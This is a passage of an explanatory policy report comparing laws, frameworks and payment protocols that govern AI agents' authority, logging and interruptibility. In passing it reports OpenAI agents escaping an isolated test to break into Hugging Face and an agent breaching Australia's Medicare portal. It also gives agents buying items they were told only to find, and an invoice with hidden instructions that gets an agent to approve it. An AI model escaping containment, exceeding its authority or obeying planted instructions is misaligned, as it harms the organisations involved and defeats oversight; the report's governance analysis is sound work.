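| FSB sound practices | None as a separate practice; human oversight and explainability come closest | Nonbinding consultation text | 10 June 2026 |
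| SR 26-2 (United States) | None, because agentic AI is out of scope | Supervisory guidance | April 2026 |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | None by name; covers the model inside an agent | Supervisory guideline | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |

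## What general laws and bills require

Most companies that run agents are not banks, so they are mainly subject to laws that apply across the economy. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed, but nearly all its relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most of the agents described so far are not high-risk.

### Which agents the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system mainly by its purpose, so an agent that transfers money without human approval can be subject to fewer requirements than a program that scores exam papers.

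A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. An agent that rejects job applicants or decides who gets a loan is therefore normally high-risk. Buying shirts, booking flights, paying a printer's invoice and refunding kettles are not listed.

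Some systems used in the listed areas are also not classed as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only finds interview times for candidates would probably qualify. If it also profiles the candidates, it is high-risk however narrow its task. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, decides whether the exception applies, but has to document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

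General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the Act relies on the purpose the provider specifies. If a customer uses an agent sold for office work to reject job applicants, the customer has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Under amendments adopted in July 2026, the original maker must then give the customer documentation, a list of known failures and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many makers will presumably include that ban in their terms, leaving the customer responsible for logs and a stop mechanism in software it can't inspect.

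The Act's duties for deployers, those who use an AI system under their own authority, don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a supposedly isolated test, so it isn't clear that the high-risk rules would have applied to them even if their task had been on the high-risk list.

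The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation. Among other criteria, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can reverse the result, both of which are relevant to agents. But it can add uses only within the areas already listed, so it could add another kind of hiring agent, while covering a general shopping agent would probably require a change to the Act.

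### Logs, overseers and a stop button

Suppose an employer uses an agent to read job applications, reject weak candidates and invite the others to interview. Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the result. A recruitment log might therefore satisfy the Act without recording which manager told the agent to reject everyone with a two-year career gap. Technical standards could specify the fields for other systems, and the July amendments require the Commission to request standards without undue delay.

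Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the agent be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. This is close to interruptibility as defined here, and the safe state is the valuable part. A recruitment agent that stopped after rejecting 200 of 500 applicants, with no list of which 200, would not be in a safe state.

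These measures only have to be appropriate and proportionate, which gives providers some discretion. The article covers the system's design and doesn't separately require anyone to revoke the agent's credentials. A button on the provider's dashboard could halt the agent but leave its access to the employer's email account intact.

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer has reason to think using the agent as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This partly answers Perez's complaint that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, although the employer must still decide when the evidence is strong enough.

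Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent rejected an applicant in January and the applicant first suspects discrimination in September, both companies may have lawfully deleted their logs by then. The requirement covers only logs under their control, so if the agent sent its rejections through another company's email service, the Act doesn't require the employer to collect that company's records and match them to its own.

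Of the five demands, the Act is strong on interruption and fairly strong on visible action. It is weaker on authority, because the logging rules don't require a link between each action and the person who authorised it. A system's intended purpose limits its use in general, but isn't a mandate for a particular task. The Act's closest equivalent to an enforcement point is the duty in Article 9 to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the provider chooses how.

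### What changed in July 2026

The amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, but mainly delays when they apply. The duties for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The employer with the recruitment agent therefore has about another year before the rules on logs and stop buttons apply to it.

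Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people, including ordinary agents, so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that phones a shop has to make clear that it is a machine, but it doesn't have to prove whom it acts for.

The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. A system used only for automation or convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The Commission can limit several duties, including logging and oversight, for AI in some regulated products where other EU law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

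A less noticed change makes the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of a company's compliance when that company makes both the model and the agent built on it, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and some financial uses. The Office can demand information and inspect premises, and if it finds a breach, it can charge the company for the Office's costs. One specialist body seems better placed than 27 national authorities to read the logs of agents from the largest AI developers. But the Office can enforce only the duties in the Act, and few of those apply to a shopping agent.

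### When missing evidence counts against the maker

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, takes effect sooner and doesn't depend on the high-risk list. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It contains no general duty to keep logs, but not having them can weaken a company's defence against a liability claim.

Suppose a woman asks a home assistant to delete duplicate photographs and it deletes the whole family archive. To win compensation, she must prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She can't inspect the software, so the Directive helps her in stages.

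1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take account of trade secrets.
3. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
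4. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A record of her request, the exact deletion command and the warning she saw could defeat the claim, for instance by showing that she had confirmed deleting the entire folder. A maker that kept no such record would have to argue from how the product usually behaves.

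Logs can also prove the claimant's case, so a company might keep as few as possible. The fourth stage makes that risky, because a lack of records is part of what makes a case hard to prove. It is still unclear how courts will treat a maker that never created a log.

The Directive's biggest limitation for agents is that it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Only individuals can claim, and a purely financial loss isn't enough. The shirt buyer couldn't use it to recover an unwanted $30 charge, nor could the retailer recover the kettle refunds it gave to the wrong people. Agents' mistakes often cause only financial loss, so the Directive doesn't cover much of the harm discussed here.

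### The AI AGENT Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), comes much closer to the shopping case, but Congress has not enacted it. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

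Sen. Mark Warner released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June. Its central term is the "custodial user agent", software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

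The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced bill as having four main parts: the user's right to delegate, the platform's duty to work with agents, the agent's duties to the user, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The June draft also had all four parts, but it treated records slightly differently. It required real-time records that the user could ask to see and left auditability to technical standards, while the firm's summary of the introduced bill lists "real-time auditable records" among the agent's duties.

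The draft also gives an agent duties to its user that go beyond the five demands. The agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It may use personal data only for the service the user has delegated, and not for advertising. No contract or consent form can waive these duties. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, compares them to the duties of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. An agent that steered every purchase to its maker's commercial partner could meet the five demands but would probably violate these duties.

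The draft also bars an agent from transferring any of its authority to another company's agent unless the user has given express, specific and revocable permission and the recipient takes on the same duties. In the flight example, the traveller's assistant couldn't bring in another company's booking agent without the traveller's permission. The clause doesn't require the recipient to get less authority than the giver, so it isn't full attenuation. It also seems to let a provider split a job among its own sub-agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill doesn't list this restriction among the agent's duties, so it is safest to attribute the exact wording only to the draft.

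#### Registration and certification

Under the draft, an agent's provider has to register with the FTC before the agent can use a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, but the FTC or a recognised certification body then has to evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC can revoke the registration of a provider that breaks its duties, and it counts each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Someone who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping assistant would have to register.

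A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties, but the FTC could overturn that presumption with evidence. The draft bars a certifier if a single agent provider or platform owns it, controls it or supplies most of its revenue. This wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that Zeltser saw in AIUC-1. A certifier that got a tenth of its income from each of ten clients would meet the revenue limit but still depend on the companies it certifies for all its income.

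#### Access through a separate door

In exchange for these duties, registered agents would gain the right to do what their users can do on large platforms, under fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform could set security standards, but it would have to file them with the FTC, explain each refusal and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem. The June draft set this time at 14 days but put the figure in square brackets, a sign that it wasn't settled. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could order access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

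This could do more than the bill's penalties to make providers adopt controls, because a provider that wants its agent to work on the biggest sites would have a commercial reason to register, keep records and honour revocations. But platforms would also have to admit agents they distrust. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that mandatory access might give attackers more ways in. That concern is timely because Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

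The bill assumes that agents will use a separate interface built for them. According to the law firm, it doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the site as the user. Many agents work this way today, and a provider that disliked the bill's duties might have a reason to keep it that way.

Many of the rules and standards that Senator Warner's discussion draft relies on don't exist yet. The draft would give the FTC 180 days after enactment to write rules for verifying agents' requests and revoking their authority. NIST, whose current identity project concerns companies' own agents, would have the same time to identify or develop standards for delegation credentials, real-time revocation and auditable records. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that Warner probably began with a discussion draft because these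 prerequisites are missing.

#### What it would do for the shirt buyer

Suppose the shop is large enough for the bill to apply and the agent is registered. The user told the agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, so the purchase broke the duty to follow directions. The user could request the agent's records and complain to the FTC. If the new standards produced a credential that allowed only searching, and the shop checked it, the order would have failed at checkout.

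If the order went through anyway, the old problem would remain, because the draft doesn't expressly require the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service to record a common reference. Only the agent has to keep records of its actions for the user, and it has to delete them if the user asks. A dishonest buyer could tell the agent to erase the instruction "buy it" and then dispute the charge, although the shop would still have any credential the agent had presented.

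According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the draft bill also doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill would only have a group of agencies develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes.

The draft also provides little for interrupting an agent. A user could revoke the agent's authority and have the platform notified promptly, but the draft does not require that an agent be stopped mid-task and matters left in a known state. Settra (2026), in *The Framework Podcast*, mentions a separate bipartisan bill from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, whose name at least suggests an interest in the problem.

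### Britain's joint regulators

Britain has no comparable bill. Its four main digital regulators published a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, on 31 March 2026 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The four are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. The paper is explicitly not a statement of policy, but all four agree that existing law covers agents and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it.

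The most concrete requirements come from data protection law. According to the paper, the ICO's rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. Unlike the AI Act's logging duty, these requirements aren't limited to listed high-risk uses, so they could apply to an ordinary shopping or customer-service agent that handles personal data. Data protection law also requires firms to use no more personal data than they need, which limits how much they can log.

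The paper also recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before acting, but it doesn't suggest where to set them. A firm could choose $50 or $50,000 and claim to have followed the advice, although the higher figure would be hard to defend after a bad purchase.

On loyalty, the regulators worry that undisclosed partnerships may influence what an agent recommends, and they suggest that disclosure might help. Disclosure is a much weaker measure than Warner's proposed ban on self-dealing. It relies on users reading the disclosure and acting on it, though many of them delegated the task to avoid reading. One retail assistant could concern all four regulators at once, so their agreement that each regime still applies may matter more in practice than any single recommendation.

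### Singapore, China and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, and only the tools and data it needs. It also advises them to have people approve actions at significant checkpoints and to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework covers the five demands more evenly than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary. A company that ignores it is still responsible for what its agents do.

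In China, general laws that predate today's agents require companies to keep some of the same evidence. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and the E-Commerce Law requires shopping platforms to keep transaction information for at least three years. If the shirt shop were a Chinese platform, the order would still be on file long after the AI Act's minimum period for logs had passed. But the transaction rule covers the sale, not what the buyer told the agent, so the records it requires wouldn't settle whether the buyer had authorised the order.

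Australia's government is planning a crackdown on AI after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government didn't hear about the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia has no row in the table below because the planned crackdown isn't yet a rule.

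The three-month silence exposes a gap in the five demands. Even perfect logs of what OpenAI's agent did would have been no use to Medicare until somebody told it to ask for them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the organisation whose system the agent entered. To cover this case, an Australian law would need to set a deadline for telling that organisation directly.

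| Instrument | Clear authority | Bounded scope | Enforceable policy | Visible action | Interruptibility | Binding force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III systems | No link to each action | Intended purpose only | Risk reduction by design | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Yes, to a safe state | Binding law | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | No | Indirectly, through disclosure | No | Binding, through national law | Products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
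| US AI AGENT Act | Yes | Yes | Partly, through platform access | Real-time records | Revocation only | None; not enacted | Introduced 21 July 2026 |
| DRCF paper (UK) | No specific method | Approval thresholds | General guardrails | Traceable logs, under ICO rules | Human oversight in general | None, but existing laws bind | 31 March 2026 |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring | Yes | Voluntary | January 2026 |
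| China's cybersecurity and e-commerce laws | No | No | No | Network logs and transaction records | No | Binding law | In force |

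## What companies ask for when they deploy agents

Few of these laws contain much about an agent that approves a company's supplier invoices, but the company still has good reasons to control it. If the agent approves a fake invoice, the company loses the money. Its auditors will also want to know who authorised each payment. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, advises security chiefs to build an inventory of their agents before an audit requires one. But in a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, only 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

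Customers also ask suppliers about security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses, found that 41% of large businesses required suppliers to hold some kind of certificate or accreditation, up from 21% a year earlier. Among businesses of all sizes, 11% did. Some businesses also sent suppliers security questionnaires. These demands concern security in general, but a supplier whose agent handles customers' data should expect questions about the agent as well.

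Companies sometimes buy a system even when the supplier gives a bad answer. One medium-sized business told the survey's interviewers that it had complained about the lack of multi-factor authentication in a new customer-records system, then adopted the system anyway.

### The World Economic Forum's profile

In May 2026, the World Economic Forum published the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a template companies can use to set their own rules for agents. A company first writes general guidelines for all its agents, then completes a profile for each deployment. An agent that handles both invoices and travel bookings would need two profiles.

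Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to approve supplier invoices up to $2,000. The table lists the profile's seven sections, with invented entries for this agent.

| Section | What it records | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its boundaries and its owner | Approves invoices from registered suppliers. Owner: Dana Reyes, head of accounts payable |
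| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | US accounts office. Reads orders, delivery records and invoices |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, and who approves the conditional ones | Permitted: approve invoices up to $2,000 that match an order and a delivery. Conditional: larger invoices, mismatches, and suppliers whose bank details changed in the past 30 days go to the finance manager. Prohibited: adding suppliers or changing bank details |
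| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces the limits and how staff can stop the agent | The accounts system refuses larger approvals from the agent and caps its daily total at $100,000. Reyes or the finance manager can pause it |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests required before release and before any increase in authority | 500 old invoices, 50 of them with planted errors. No higher limit without six months of good results |
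| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live records, problems and every material change | A log of each approval and the rule applied. An accountant rechecks 50 invoices a week |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the deployment, and when they must review it | Reyes and the financial controller sign. They review it every six months, and immediately after a wrong payment, a new model or a new tool |

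The agent can approve a $1,400 invoice for chair legs that matches the order and the delivery. A $2,300 invoice goes to the finance manager. So does a $900 invoice from a supplier that changed its bank account last week, because the change could signal fraud. The Forum also recommends time limits for escalation, so the furniture maker might have the agent send an invoice to the controller if the finance manager hasn't answered within two days, and the agent should never treat silence as approval.

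The completion tests are the best part of the template. Section D isn't complete until staff have tested pausing the agent, revoking its access and shutting it down safely, and have confirmed that it can't bypass its controls in normal operation. No critical limit may depend solely on another AI system monitoring the agent. The $2,000 limit also applies to any agent that the invoice agent calls.

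A completed profile can still miss the important rule. A supplier could split a $5,700 order into three invoices of $1,900, and the agent would approve all three. To prevent this, Reyes would need to add a condition to section C that sends any invoice from an order above $2,000 to the finance manager. Duet describes a similar real case, in which an agent running a café in Stockholm as an experiment in AI management ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Ordering supplies was part of its job, so a list of permitted actions wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Someone would have had to think of checking orders against the menu.

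The Forum based the profile on workshops and interviews and calls it an early contribution to a standard. The Forum hasn't shown that companies using the profile lose less money. The closest academic evidence comes from a small study. In *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, Buiting (2026) designed a similar record and assessed it at CGI Netherlands, an IT-services company, partly through a questionnaire answered by six people. The design was coherent, but it depended on organisational groundwork that is often only partly in place.

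### What the contract has to add

If the furniture maker buys the agent from a vendor, the maker's own profile doesn't bind that vendor. Commercial contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how many have terms written for agents. But the invoice example suggests what a buyer should ask for.

The furniture maker's accounts system records each approval, but the vendor may hold the only record of what the agent read beforehand. The contract should let the buyer export those logs and require the vendor to keep them long enough to cover disputes that arise late. It should also require the vendor to report incidents within a set time, perhaps 24 hours, including incidents at other customers that use the same agent, because a flaw that let through a fake invoice elsewhere could do the same here.

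The buyer can disable the agent's account in its own system, but it needs a contractual right to make the vendor halt the agent's program and any sub-agents and provide a list of unfinished invoices. The buyer should also be able to refuse new sub-agents. Otherwise, the vendor could pass the buyer's invoices to a company the buyer has never heard of.

The liability cap is probably the hardest clause to negotiate, because a small customer rarely has the bargaining power to raise it. Software vendors commonly limit what they owe to about a year's fees. If the agent costs $12,000 a year, six wrongly approved invoices of $2,000 would reach the cap. If the agent wrongly approved its full daily limit of $100,000, the furniture maker would bear $88,000 of the loss.

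### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss, but many insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing these exclusions. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them spreading through commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage to others, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Most policyholders hadn't checked whether their policies excluded AI.

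Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally thinks insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it benefits if underwriters see a gap. The article also reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is roughly right, an insurer that asks only about passwords and backups will learn little about an agent.

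Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an invoice and the agent approves it. The furniture maker could argue that this was a cyberattack. That argument is harder to make if the agent pays the wrong supplier without outside interference. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are struggling to determine whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker and who is liable for the losses it causes. Rosanes warned in July, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026), that disputes might already be forming, and Lyons expects fights over the new exclusions in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). The furniture maker's logs could settle such a dispute by showing whether the invoice contained hidden instructions.

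Evidence of human review may also matter. According to Insurance Business' *UK businesses bullish on AI*, underwriters think using AI output in professional advice without adequate oversight could count as negligence.

In ordinary cyber security, a certificate can make insurance cheaper. One charity told the UK government survey that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate. It isn't clear that any certificate for agents has a similar effect across the market, though AIUC sells insurance linked to its own certificate. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would then lose money when its blocking failed,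 but it would also have a reason to blame losses on actions it couldn't see.

### How many companies have working controls?

Official surveys have the most representative samples but mostly cover AI in general. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses, including 1,870 that use AI. Of the AI users, 5% had a formal written policy on AI and 12% had informal guidance. (The survey's summary reports that 17% had no policy, but the detailed results show that 17% had one.) In the breaches survey, 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices for managing its security risks, and 31% had no plans for any.

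Agents may still be too rare for these surveys to study separately. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. The Office for National Statistics found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 49% of those with at least 250 used AI in June 2026, so agents may be more common now.

Most figures on agents come from surveys paid for by companies that sell security products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Strata Survey Finds That Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* reports one from September and October 2025, commissioned by Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Of the organisations surveyed, only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, though another 32% had records that weren't updated in real time. Only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system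 in every environment. The share that logs some actions is presumably higher, because logging is easier than reliable tracing.

The best figure on stopping AI systems comes from ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. In the same poll of more than 3,400 digital trust professionals, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed, so the true share could be higher. But organisations that employ digital trust professionals are probably better prepared than most. ISACA also sells training in AI security, which gives it an interest in finding gaps.

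| Control | Share that has it | Who answered | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practices for AI | 24% | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | UK government |
| Real-time inventory of agents | 21% | Organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey | Strata Identity |
| Actions traceable in every environment | 28% | The same organisations | Strata Identity |
| Documented, regularly tested shutdown process for AI | 12% | More than 3,400 IT, audit and security professionals | ISACA |

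The wording of a question can change the result a lot. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% can't clearly tell AI agents from humans. Security Point Break (2026) describes the same 68% as unable to do so "very clearly", which would include people who can do it fairly well. The survey was commissioned by the security vendor Aembit and had 228 responses.

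### A policy is easier to write than a control

In ISACA's poll, 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, about three times the share with a regularly tested shutdown process. So at least roughly two-thirds of the organisations with a policy had no regularly tested shutdown process that their staff knew of.

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey shows a similar gap for agents. IT Brief UK reports that 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails on what their agents may do. But when an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% block the action automatically, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*. Another 38% require human approval, which can also stop the action if the agent has to wait for it, and 24% require a log entry. If the furniture maker only logged violations, the log would record the agent's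 approval of a $50,000 invoice but not prevent it.

According to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents*, 68% of respondents in the same survey were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. Some of them may have been confident because they had just searched for unknown agents and found them, but a company that keeps finding unknown agents probably hasn't found them all.

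### The cost to small firms

Among British businesses that use AI, 56% of large ones have a formal policy on it, compared with 8% of those with up to nine employees and 3% of sole traders. Small firms have less to write down but also fewer people to do the checking. The Forum lets a company decide how much detail its profile needs, but still expects a deployment owner and a separate person who accepts the risk. In a four-person firm, one person may fill both roles, leaving nobody independent to approve the agent's limits.

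Checking also takes up a larger share of the time an agent saves at a small firm. If rechecking an invoice takes three minutes, the furniture maker's weekly sample of 50 takes two and a half hours, a tenth of the time needed to check all 500 of its weekly invoices by hand. A firm with 40 invoices a week could check them all by hand in two hours. To learn as much about the agent's error rate each week, it would have to recheck all 40, so the agent would save it no time.

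A small firm would do better to buy accounting software with a fixed spending limit, a log and a pause button built in. If large customers persuade a vendor to build these controls by asking about them in questionnaires, small customers may get them too, unless the vendor reserves them for its most expensive plan.

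## What payment networks, websites and utilities ask for before letting an agent in

A company's agent also has to satisfy whoever operates the systems it connects to. A card network can decline an agent's payment, and a website can refuse its request, without waiting for legislation. The AI AGENT Act is still a bill, but Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). On 2 July, Visa announced that agents had made real purchases from four European merchants, with more than 30 card issuers taking part (TinyFish, *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*).

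Visa's rules bind the financial institutions in its network, and a shop has further obligations under its contract with the company that handles its card payments. Visa leaves some security details out of the public edition of its rules. In its British rulebook for payments between bank accounts, Visa (2026) reserves the right to impose conditions on participation. Anyone who dislikes a condition can leave, but few shops can afford to stop taking Visa.

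### Google's protocol, message by message

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. AP2 turns a user's limits into signed files that shops and payment companies can check. In one example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user won't be there for the purchase, so it takes seven steps.

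1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits for a purchase that doesn't exist yet. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops. The Payment Mandate lists the card, the permitted payees and the maximum price.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the user these limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. Each contains the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching private key can use it.
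3. The price drops. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed description of the checkout.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed description, which ties the payment to these shoes at this price.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details. The provider checks the purchase against the user's limits and issues a payment token. It may also send the mandate to the card network.
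6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks that the cart is the one it signed and that it meets every limit.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token covers this checkout. The processor and the shop then return signed receipts.

If a check fails, the agent receives a receipt with an error and the purchase stops. A shop that isn't sure what the user wanted can also require the user to come back and confirm. Open mandates aren't needed when the user is present at checkout, because the user approves the finished cart directly.

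The checks have to run in deterministic code, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to the agent. The cart must match the user's request exactly. If the user asked for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, a cart with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does a cart without socks. The shirt agent would have failed at step 5, because the user had never signed a mandate to buy anything and the credential provider is not allowed to issue a payment token without one.

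The credential provider doesn't need to see what the user bought, because the Payment Mandate contains only the hash of the checkout. AP2 also requires the shop to use a type of signature that is different each time, so a payment company can't work out what was in the cart by hashing likely carts.

### What AP2 leaves open

AP2's biggest weakness is that the user doesn't have to sign the mandate. It allows a "trusted agent provider" to sign instead, and the sample mandate in the documentation is labelled with an agent provider's key. A shop that accepts such a mandate relies on the provider's word that the user approved the limits. The same company may also run the agent, the trusted surface and the credential provider, and it would then be checking itself in most of the checks before the shop's own.

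Enforcing a budget of $200 a month also requires someone to add up the month's purchases, whereas a shop can check a price limit by looking at one cart. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and an agent that an attacker controls won't comply. The credential provider could catch the second attempt if it kept a record of the first.

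AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves several other matters out of scope, including passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. It also doesn't specify who bears a loss. Card networks can use the signed mandates and receipts as evidence when they write their own liability rules.

AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep that evidence or how to retrieve it. Suppose the user disputes the shoe purchase after five months, and the shop deleted its Checkout Mandate after four. The credential provider still has a Payment Mandate for $95, but can't tell from a hash which shoes the user bought. If the agent's provider has deleted its copy too, no one can use the signatures to settle what was in the cart. AP2 notes that an automated way to request the missing mandate would be very useful, but leaves it for later.

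### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

The card networks' schemes overlap with AP2 but start from different problems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly a way for shops to recognise agents. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that shops, or the companies that deliver their web pages, check each agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Mastercard runs a similar scheme and adds Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user authorised, which The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent, co-developed with Google* describes as aligned with AP2.

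| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signed requests, checked against a registry of approved agents | Signed requests, checked before they reach the shop; Mastercard approves the agents |
| Spending limits | Limits, merchant categories and required approvals, through a partnership with OpenAI | No separate limit in the published outline; AP2 mandates can carry one |
| Proof of what the user wanted | A passkey links each payment to a verified user and an instruction | Verifiable Intent confirms the cart, or helps the shop decide whether to ask the user again |
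| Disputes | No category for agents in the public guide | No category for agents in the public guide |
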